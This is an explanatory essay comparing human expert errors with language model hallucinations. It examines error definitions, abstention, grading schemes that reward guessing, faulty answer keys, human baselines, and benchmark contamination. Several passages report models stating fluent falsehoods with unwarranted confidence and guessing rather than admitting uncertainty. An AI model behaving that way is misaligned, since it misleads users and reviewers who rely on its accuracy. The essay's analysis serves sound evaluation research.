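# Comparing human expert errors with language model hallucinations as evidence about reliability

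## The comparison and the arguments built on it

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text. Its makers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A common response to worries about hallucination is that people, including experts, make mistakes too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a much-quoted version of this response in May 2025. He said he suspected that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", and added that it depends on how one measures. *Anthropic CEO Claims AI Models Hallucinate Less Than Humans* (Zeff, 2025) reported the claim for TechCrunch, and Business Today's *Anthropic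 CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) quoted his wording.

Amodei was speaking at Anthropic's first developer event about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic defends AI despite hallucinations*, he argued that hallucinations do not stand in the way of AGI, since broadcasters and politicians also get things wrong all the time. He conceded that the confident tone of a model's false statements might be a problem. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees hallucination as a major obstacle to AGI. Amodei's remark was a guess offered to support a claim about how far the technology can go, and he did not infer from it that hallucinations will disappear.

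The guess is also hard to check because most hallucination tests compare models with one another and not with people, as Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans* points out. HalluHard, a typical example from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model adds two follow-up questions to each. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives a hallucination rate of about 30 percent for the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, and 85.1 percent for the small model GPT-5-nano, but it gives no rates for people. Judging whether 30 percent is good or bad next to a law librarian with a search engine would require a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task.

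### Error, hallucination and four related terms

An *error* is an output, from a person or a model, that is wrong or lacks the support the task requires. A pharmacist who writes 50 milligrams instead of 5 has made an error.

A *hallucination* is a kind of error in which a language model presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, also treats hallucination as a special case of error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. An expert asked it about "BVI noise", a term from helicopter acoustics in which "BVI" stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction". The system expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and gave a consistent explanation of the wrong thing, which a non-expert could easily have believed.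 *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) distinguishes intrinsic errors, where the output contradicts the source, from extrinsic ones, where the model adds content that the source does not support.

An *omission* is relevant information that an answer or document leaves out. The May 2026 Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described a Yale School of Medicine study in which AI-written clinical notes often left out how long the patient had had symptoms, an omission that can occur in a note with no false sentences.

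*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a person or system answers correctly. It does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions (declining to answer or saying "I don't know").

*Reliability* is how consistently a person or system performs a task correctly across cases, repetitions and conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for the same date three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

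*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days when she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, sees hallucination as a calibration problem. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, she says that current tests push models to answer everything, but that a model that always declined to answer would be useless.

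In these terms, Amodei's claim covers only how often one kind of error occurs, and it does not cover omissions. His worry about the confident tone is about calibration, and a model could hallucinate less often than people do and still be worse calibrated.

### Four conclusions that people draw

People use the comparison to support at least four different claims, often without noticing when they move from one to another:

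- The model is good enough to use.
- Its errors do not show that it lacks understanding.
- Putting it in the place of people would reduce errors.
- Developers can fix its errors.

In August 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said the company would keep telling users to double-check answers until its models were "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". Free Press Journal reported that GPT-5 was then giving wrong answers about 10 percent of the time. Turley's standard is demanding, and it is wrong for some purposes, because an error rate that is acceptable in marketing could be unacceptable in cooking. *Tech experts are starting to doubt* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes the president of Jasper, a company that sells AI writing tools to marketers, who called hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave his customers ideas. The same article reports that Ganesh Bagler,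 a computer scientist who works on AI-generated recipes, told OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman that a hallucinated recipe is a serious problem.

A person may not be the right comparison either. Where a model takes over work that ordinary software did, the natural baseline is the software's error rate, and AlixPartners' *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that models do worse than the software they replace. Axbom, in a short post, makes a broader objection and calls the "humans make mistakes too" defence bizarre, because he uses a calculator to get the right answer every time. That seems too strong as a general objection, since no software drafts contracts as reliably as a calculator does arithmetic.

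The comparison is most useful for assessing claims about understanding. People make slips in simple arithmetic at measurable rates, and nobody concludes that they don't understand it. Some sceptics are therefore wrong to argue that a system which makes slips in addition cannot understand addition, whichever of the two error rates is higher. Amodei's point that a system can be fallible and still reach a human level is broadly similar. However, the comparison can't show that the model does understand. In an interview for *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, holds that an AI "doesn't understand the world because it doesn't inhabit it", and counting errors on either side would not settle whether she is right.

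Whether a model can replace a person is a separate question, because the answer depends on the setting in which each works. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, cites Altman's claim that ChatGPT is "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". She objects that such claims rest on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, rather than on extended assessment in real settings. Real settings also contain checks, and Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, list some that hospitals have developed for human mistakes. Staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards.

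A comparison of raw error rates leaves out how many errors reviewers catch. In a hypothetical example, doctors err in 6 cases out of 100 and their colleagues catch 4 of those errors, so 2 reach patients. A model errs in only 4 cases out of 100, but its mistakes read so smoothly that the same colleagues catch only 1, so 3 reach patients. Patients are worse off with the model even though its error rate is lower. Whether real reviewers catch fewer of a model's errors is an empirical question.

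Replacing people with a model changes who does the work, but it doesn't require changing the model. The claim that developers can fix the model's errors means that its error rate would fall if someone changed the model or how people use it.

### The optimistic argument

Few people set out the reasoning from expert error to fixable model error in full. It usually arrives as a remark that doctors make mistakes as well and that medicine has learned to deal with them. Written out, it goes like this:

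1. Experts make errors at some rate.
2. The model's error rate is similar or lower.
3. The two rates measure the same thing.
4. Similar error rates have similar causes.
5. Known means, such as second opinions and checklists, reduce expert error.
6. So known means can reduce model error too.

Nobody disputes the first premise, and the fifth is reasonable for many kinds of expert work. The second and third have to be measured for each task, because they may hold for one and fail for another. The argument depends on the fourth, which is false as a general rule. Two factories can each ship 3 percent defective parts, one because a cutting tool has worn down and the other because the drawing has a wrong dimension. Replacing the tool would help only the first factory.

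A defender could weaken the fourth premise to say only that model errors happen to resemble expert errors in the respects that matter for correcting them. Schneier and Sanders agree that existing ways of catching human mistakes should work on a model's mistakes so far as those are human-like, but they argue that they mostly aren't. People's errors cluster at the edges of what they know, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. A model's errors, Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025, turn up at seemingly random points across subjects, and the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

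Schneier and Sanders gave counterexamples to their own thesis. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, just as they can change people's answers in opinion polls. Models also tend to lose track of the middle of a long document, which they compare to human distraction. Their description fits models that are now nearly two years old, and developers have changed models a good deal since. Still, it shows what a defender of the weaker premise would have to establish, and equal error rates are not enough to establish it.

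The conclusion could still be true, because developers might find ways to reduce model errors that are unrelated to how experts reduce theirs. For example, Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a method no human expert would tolerate.

### The pessimistic mirror image

The opposite argument starts from the "more surprising ways" in Amodei's remark:

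1. Models invent things that no expert would invent.
2. Errors of that kind come from the way the model works, and not from a lapse.
3. Nobody can remove such errors without replacing the kind of system that makes them.
4. So nobody can fix hallucination in language models.

Many examples support the first premise. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) describes a summer reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times that paired real authors with books they never wrote. A critic who had read those authors would not invent novels by them. The article also cites legal expert Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, which has more than 30 cases from May 2025 in which lawyers relied on hallucinated material. Mitchell describes a stranger kind of failure. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to arithmetic word problems, such as mentioning that five of the kiwis a boy had picked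 were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse.

But the premise covers only some of the errors models make. *Plausibility as Failure* also lists "truthfulness errors", in which a model repeats a misconception that many people hold and would state in the same words.

The second premise has better support than strangeness alone could give it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains a mathematical argument that the objectives used in training would produce some errors even if the training text contained none. Even so, the third premise doesn't follow, at least if "fix" can mean "make much rarer". In the HalluHard test, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60 percent to about 30 percent, with no change to the model itself. On the research questions, its rate of citing sources wrongly fell from 38.6 to 7 percent. But 30 percent is still a lot,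 and on those research questions the model with web search still attributed unsupported claims to its sources 29.5 percent of the time. These results therefore don't refute a pessimist who meant that nobody can get rid of hallucination entirely.

A July 2026 article by AlixPartners, a consulting firm, shows how easily the two meanings are confused. The firm reports error rates of 3 to 14 percent where companies feed a model well-controlled data. It argues that these errors cannot be "engineered out" because they are not conventional software defects, then welcomes a new model that flags gaps in its own reasoning. These claims can all be right only if "engineered out" means removed entirely.

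### The dispute of 2023 and what came after

The first big public quarrel on the subject has the same ambiguity. In June 2023 Altman told an audience in New Delhi that OpenAI would get hallucination to "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years, after which "we won't still talk about these". O'Brien contrasted this with the view of Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who said "This isn't fixable" because the technology doesn't match the uses people propose for it.

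Altman and Bender disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Altman predicted improvement. Bender allowed that developers might tune models to be right more often, but expected the remaining errors to be the obscure ones that readers find hardest to notice. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in the same article that models would always predict some words inaccurately. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's, disagreed more directly. According to Turing Post's summary, Sutskever expected training on human feedback to reduce hallucinations and eventually eliminate them, and LeCun replied that such feedback would not be enough because the problem was in the architecture.

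The forecasts that gave dates now look too optimistic. Altman's period ended between December 2024 and June 2025, and Dario Amodei was still answering questions about hallucination in May 2025. *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024) reported a similar forecast made in April 2024 by Raza Habib, head of the software company Humanloop. In January 2026, Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) observed that the problem its staff had pointed out in spring 2023 was still there. The prediction that nobody would be talking about hallucinations was wrong. The prediction of "a much, much better place" is harder to judge, since Altman named no rate. The missed deadlines are weak evidence for Bender's side, because the rate may have fallen considerably since the forecasts were made.

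Both camps are still making their case. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has claimed that AI is "no longer hallucinating". The Decoder rejected this claim, and the HalluHard figures contradict it. Sutskever now sounds closer to his old opponents. Mitchell quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing". Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, told Axios in 2026 that models are "plausibility engines" and that a fall in hallucinations does not comfort him, because the obvious mistakes disappear first and the convincing ones remain. His view is close to what Bender expected in 2023, and it is compatible with a falling total because it concerns which errors are left.

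### The question both arguments leave open

Optimists take similar error rates in language models and human experts as a sign that hallucinations can be reduced, while pessimists take differences in the kinds of errors as a sign that they can't. Neither side has examined how the hallucination rate changes when people try to reduce it.

Let *r*(*c*) be the error rate under conditions *c*, which include the tools, the instructions and the checking. Comparing experts with a model under conditions *c*₀ gives two numbers, *r*<sub>expert</sub>(*c*₀) and *r*<sub>model</sub>(*c*₀). Whether the model's errors are fixable, meaning that a specified change lowers their rate, depends on the difference between *r*<sub>model</sub>(*c*₀) and *r*<sub>model</sub>(*c*₁), where *c*₁ is the conditions after the change. That difference does not involve the experts' error rate.

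Two models could each err on 10 percent of questions, the same rate as a group of experts, but for different reasons. If users supplied the relevant documents, a model that erred because it lacked facts might drop to 3 percent, while one that erred because it misread the questions would stay at 10 percent. Comparing the models' original error rates with the experts' would not show this difference.

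The level of an error rate may still carry some information about how the rate could change. If experts err on only 1 percent of the questions, the task allows a rate that low, so a model at 10 percent has room to improve. If good experts fail on 30 percent, some of the errors may come from ambiguous questions or a faulty answer key, which improving the model would not fix. Both cases give information about the task, and only indirectly about the model. *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book that warns of extinction from AI, says it is unclear how hard hallucinations will be to get rid of. Does the level of an error rate show anything more about how the rate would respond to a change?

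## What an error rate counts

The third premise of the optimistic argument was that the expert's error rate and the model's error rate measure the same thing. Anyone who reports an error rate has to decide which outputs count as errors, which answers are right, what to divide by (questions, answers, sentences or documents), and how much time and help the test-taker gets. If the two rates differ on any of these choices, they aren't comparable, and they often differ on several.

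Researchers don't agree on what to count. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) notes that the field has no settled working definition of hallucination, and proposes defining it as a statement without qualifying language that an expert judges to be incoherent, factually wrong or unverified. "Unverified" includes claims with no source, so a chatbot that gives a Californian the correct voting rules without citing a source has hallucinated. Most doctors would also hallucinate many times a day by this definition, since few cite a source when they tell a patient what a drug does.

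Studies of AI-written summaries usually measure whether the source document supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. If a doctor writing up a consultation adds an allergy she remembers from last year, her statement is true but fails this test. Hedging also affects the error rate. Under the definition Norman and his co-authors propose, a false "this is psoriatic arthritis" is a hallucination, but "this could be psoriatic arthritis" is not. A model that learned to hedge more would therefore have a lower hallucination rate even if its medical knowledge hadn't improved.

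### From sentences to documents

A rate per sentence looks much smaller than a rate per document. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors checking AI-written notes of medical consultations found 191 hallucinated sentences among 12,999, or 1.47 percent. There were 450 notes, so the average note had about 29 sentences and 0.42 hallucinations. If each sentence independently had a 1.47 percent chance of being hallucinated, a 29-sentence note would have none with probability 0.9853<sup>29</sup>, or about 0.65, and about 35 percent of such notes would contain at least one.

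If a doctor puts a false statement in one note out of ten, her 10 percent should be compared with the 35 percent figure, not with the 1.47 percent figure, which makes her rate look terrible.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, though. The more of the 191 hallucinations share a note, the fewer notes contain any. They would affect 191 notes (42 percent) if each were in a different note, but only 64 (14 percent) if they always occurred three to a note.

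The hallucinations appear to cluster by set-up. Asgari and colleagues produced the notes with 18 different set-ups, 25 notes each. One set-up, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 hallucinations, while another produced 9. If the 54 are spread at random over their 25 notes, and the other 137 over the remaining 425, the estimated share of notes with at least one hallucination falls from 35 percent to about 31 percent. Hallucinations may also cluster within a note, for example if the model misunderstands the main complaint and carries the mistake into the diagnosis and the plan. That would lower the estimate further, but only a count of the notes with at least one hallucination would give the actual share.

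The same study's omission rate, 3.45 percent, has a different denominator from its hallucination rate. The doctors found that the notes had left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts, which are much longer than the notes. The omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, but the average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one.

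The paper cites earlier work that found at least 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note, on average. The model's 0.42 hallucinations per note look better than the human error figure, and its 3.8 omissions look about the same. This comparison is rough because different reviewers did the counting and "error" may cover more than "hallucination" does.

The right unit for an error rate depends on how people use the document. For a nurse who looks up one line in a note, the chance of reading an error is close to the rate per sentence. A lawyer needs to know the rate per brief if the judge will throw out a brief over one invented case.

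### Questions the model declines to answer

Abstentions also complicate error rates. OpenAI's web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one right answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent.

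GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than o4-mini's 24 percent. But o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers, getting 75 percent of all the questions wrong compared with 26 percent for GPT-5-thinking-mini. GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted only 48 percent of the questions, while o4-mini attempted 99 percent. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 54 percent wrong and o4-mini got 76 percent wrong. So when GPT-5-thinking-mini does answer a question of this kind, it is wrong more often than not, which the 26 percent figure doesn't show.

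Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, uses a third denominator. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. Its net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22 percent wrong. In an earlier edition, *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 percent and a net score of 20, so it got about 37 percent wrong.

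The table puts the four models side by side. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Wrong, out of answers attempted | Wrong, out of responses not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 | 33 |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57 | 37 | 6 | 39 | 86 |
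| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24 | 69 |

Claude Fable 5.1's error rate is therefore 22, 24 or 69 percent. The 69 percent is a reasonable measure of what the model does when it can't answer correctly, but a poor guide to how often a user will see a false statement. In another edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. A model can get that figure by almost always abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong, even if it can answer very few questions correctly.

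An error rate also depends on which questions are asked. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy, and it warns that this alone lowered most models' scores. The drop from 37 percent wrong for GPT-5.5 to 22 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 therefore probably understates the improvement.

The gap between the error rates of two small OpenAI models seems to come more from willingness to answer than from knowledge. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to OpenAI's 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA. Given the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 20.8 percent wrong and o4-mini got 76.8 percent wrong. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's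 error rate rose to 76.7 percent and o4-mini's to 79.3 percent.

So nearly all of the gap came from how willing each model was to answer. GPT-5-mini's accuracy also rose, from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9 percent of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43 percent of those it had chosen to answer, which means it had mostly been declining questions it would have gotten wrong.

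Whether abstaining is allowed affects comparisons with people, because experts at work often abstain. They look things up, order another test or send the patient to a colleague, which they mostly can't do in an examination. If an expert's error rate comes from an examination and a model's comes from a setting where it was free to abstain, or the other way round, the two rates differ partly because the rules on abstaining differ.

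### Marking that rewards guessing

Most examinations give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a test-taker thinks her best answer has probability *p* of being right. Writing it down earns *p* points on average, and leaving the question blank earns zero. Her best answer always has some chance of being right, even if it is only 1 in 365 for a stranger's birthday, so leaving the question blank is never the best choice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* presents this result as Observation 1 and calls the proof trivial.

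Students often guess when a test gives no credit for a blank answer, but they also learn outside school that bluffing can get them into trouble. Developers choose and tune models largely by exam-style scores, so "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes models as always in test-taking mode. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. The review is good evidence that the incentive to guess exists, but it could not measure how much of models' guessing results from that incentive.

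The paper proposes to tell the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1−*t*) points. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1−*p*) × *t*/(1−*t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1−*t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and with *t* at 0.9 it costs 9. For *t* = 0.75 the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the 2026 version. With a penalty of 2 it would pay to answer at anything above 67 percent confidence.

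"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists several Indian entrance examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT that took marks off for wrong answers. It adds that the test should state the penalty openly and that the main benchmarks should adopt it, since a few specialist hallucination tests have little influence.

The size of the penalty can decide which model looks better. Applied to the first set of SimpleQA figures, a penalty of 1 gives GPT-5-thinking-mini −4 and o4-mini −51. With no penalty, o4-mini leads by 24 to 22. The two tie when a wrong answer costs about 0.04 points, so o4-mini comes out ahead only if a false answer does less than one twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Few people who look up facts would accept that. (Neither model knew about a penalty when it answered, so this shows only how the ranking depends on the marking.)

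Kalai and colleagues found the same conflict when they tried to reduce hallucinations. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 percent of questions, but accuracy also fell, from 49 to 42 percent. A developer who watches only accuracy would reject the change. The researchers also told the models that each wrong answer would carry a penalty of 3 or 9, but the models were still badly overconfident. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

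Any penalty for errors involves a judgment about how much they matter. As the paper acknowledges, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Some tests use a much harsher rule. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark, work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, which effectively counts errors per document.

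A fair comparison between people and models must use the same marking scheme for both and include it in the instructions to both. Students who lose marks for wrong answers leave blank some questions they would otherwise have answered. Re-marking their papers by accuracy alone will underestimate them relative to a model that guessed instead of leaving blanks.

### Faulty answer keys

Some of the errors counted in an error rate are mistakes in the test itself. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks that many researchers considered finished because the best models scored around 90 to 95 percent. They gave every question to several leading models and checked by hand each question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key, removed bad questions, and called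 the results "platinum" benchmarks.

The researchers dropped 26 of the 300 questions they sampled from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. One had a farmer dividing cows among "the twenty stalls" after saying there were ten. They also dropped 86 of 250 questions from a reading-comprehension set and 352 of 600 from a set of questions about pictures. A reading question asked "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" because someone had changed "is" to "isn't" to make it unanswerable. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faults in the test accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

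The remaining failures were real. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model got everything right, although the tasks were easy. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, misidentified what "it" refers to. The models were from January 2025, so current ones may well do better, but the general finding about the tests doesn't depend on the models' age.

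Faulty keys also make test-takers look more alike than they are. Suppose 5 percent of the questions are faulty and everyone is marked wrong on them. An expert who errs on 1 percent of the other questions will have a measured error rate of about 6 percent, and a model that errs on 3 percent of them will have a rate of about 8 percent. The model makes three times as many real errors, but its measured rate is only a third higher. Anyone who argues from similar error rates should therefore check the answer key first, particularly when both rates are low.

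Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key. It could also bias a comparison with people in the models' favor. If a question is ambiguous and the models all read it as its author did, it stays in the test, and a person who reads it differently is marked wrong. For a fair comparison, the reviewers would also have to inspect the questions that people got wrong.

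In specialist fields, correcting a set of test questions afterwards may not be enough. Norman and colleagues compiled 64 questions about medicine and election procedures. A political practitioner helped write the election questions, but the researchers wrote the medical ones from public sources and then asked a physician for the answers. One question lists joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers and asks "Do I have psoriatic arthritis?" No physician could give a definite answer without examining the patient, so it is hard to see what the correct answer would be. The researchers say they learned "the hard way" that experts have to take part from the start.

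The grader can also be wrong. Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are incorrect. If a grader accepts a model's errors because they are fluent but catches a person's blunt ones, the model's measured error rate will be too low.

### Who the humans were

How a model compares with humans depends on which humans are tested. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard graduate-level science questions. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs get 65 percent of them right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34 percent even with web access. A model that got 50 percent would do much better than the non-experts and much worse than the experts, so it could accurately be reported as either better or worse than humans.

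*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, covers how developers should report human baselines. Developers should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the organisers recruited them. They should also describe the testing conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the model's test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of reference.

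*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports with the standard. All three gave several of the recommended details about their tests, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. Readers of such reports may be unable to tell whether the comparison with human results is fair.

Error rates can depend as much on the resources available as on the people tested. In the HalluHard test, web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate. Comparing a model that can search with a doctor who works from memory would partly measure the value of a search engine. Time also matters, since a specialist with two minutes per case will miss things she would catch in twenty.

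Incentives also affect human baselines. If researchers pay for each correct answer, participants will guess at everything, for the reason given in Observation 1. If researchers pay by the hour, some participants will put in little effort and the baseline will be too weak. Neither arrangement resembles a hospital, where a wrong answer can hurt a patient and lead to a lawsuit. Human baselines still have value, but beating poorly motivated participants doesn't show that a model would beat careful professionals.

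A comparison is also skewed if it uses the mean for one side and the best result for the other. For example, comparing the mean of twenty doctors with the best of five model settings favours the model. *STREAM* asks developers to justify the human summary figure when it is neither the mean nor the statistic they use for the model.

### Errors that are too rare to count

The error rates that matter in serious professional work are low, and low rates are hard to measure. Suppose a model summarises 300 documents without error. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean summaries would be (1−*p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. So the clean run rules out rates above roughly 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but it can't rule out 0.8 percent. In general, no errors in *n* independent trials gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the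 error rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The platinum benchmarks have between 100 and 274 questions each. A model with a perfect score on the smallest could still err on up to 3 percent of such questions, and a model with a perfect score on the largest could still err on up to about 1 percent.

Differences of this size matter when people look for something rare. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines a model that reads each day's news for an event that happens on about one day in a thousand. The model misclassifies 1 percent of days with the event and 1 percent of days without it. Over 100,000 days, it would flag 99 of the 100 real events and raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 days. Ten out of every eleven alarms would be false, although the model is right 99 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a human analyst with the same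 error rate. Cutting the error rate to 0.5 percent would roughly halve the false alarms, but about five in six alarms would still be false.

How many cases would it take to tell an expert with an error rate of 1 percent from a model with one of 0.5 percent? A standard approximation for the number of cases that each side needs is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1−*p*₁) + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)] / (*p*₁−*p*₂)².

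The 1.96 allows at most a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.005, the expert and the model each need about 4,700 cases. With 1,000 cases each, the expert would make 10 errors on average and the model 5, but roughly one time in eight, by chance, the model would do no better than the expert.

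The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If the cases are sentences, 4,700 would fill about 160 notes of the length in the clinical study. But if errors cluster within notes, each extra sentence from the same note adds less information. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between sentences in the same note would raise the requirement to about 390 notes.

A model can work through 4,700 cases quickly and cheaply. An expert who spends ten minutes on each would need about 780 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work, plus more time to check the answers. Taking a human error rate from an older study takes much less time and money, but that study may have counted different errors, used a different unit or given its experts different tools.

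## What an examination score shows about a person and about a model

Suppose a medical student and a language model sit the same examination under the same marking scheme, and both get 90 percent. Their error rates are comparable, but people usually want an examination score to tell them what else the student or the model can do. The same score may be good evidence of that for one and poor evidence for the other. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which most American doctors have to pass before they can practise, illustrates this difference.

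### Why a pass is evidence about a person

Each USMLE candidate answers several hundred of the many thousands of questions that examiners could ask. If the questions are a fair sample and the candidate hasn't seen them before, someone who gets 90 percent of them right would probably get about 90 percent of the others right.

Hospitals expect a candidate who can pick the right heart-failure drug from a list to be able to explain why it works and to notice when a patient on the ward shouldn't have it. An examination score doesn't guarantee this, but people who can do one of these things can usually do the others.

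Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, and one question about the definition will expose the mistake. People don't have most of the countless other possible misunderstandings of haikus, so examiners don't have to test for them.

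In the paper's formal definition, *X* is the set of all text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each piece of text in *X* as a valid or invalid use of the concept. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone set* *S* is a smallest set of items such that any *f* in *F*<sub>h</sub> that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*. A person who misunderstands the concept will therefore get at least one item in *S* wrong.

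Real examinations fall short of this standard, and some candidates pass by cramming. But American licensing authorities also require doctors to complete supervised training in a hospital, which a model that passes the examination has not done.

### Whether the model has already seen the questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Some students also see exam questions in advance. However, examiners try to keep live questions secret, while many model benchmarks have been on the public internet for years.

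Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from school mathematics to professional law. They took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for the beginning of each. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer word for word and more than 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. By that rule, 13.8 percent of the questions were contaminated, including five of nine in anatomy and three of nine in medical genetics.

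Finding a question online doesn't show that a model has learned it. The paper estimates that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The researchers calculated this figure by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than comparing accuracy on contaminated and clean questions.

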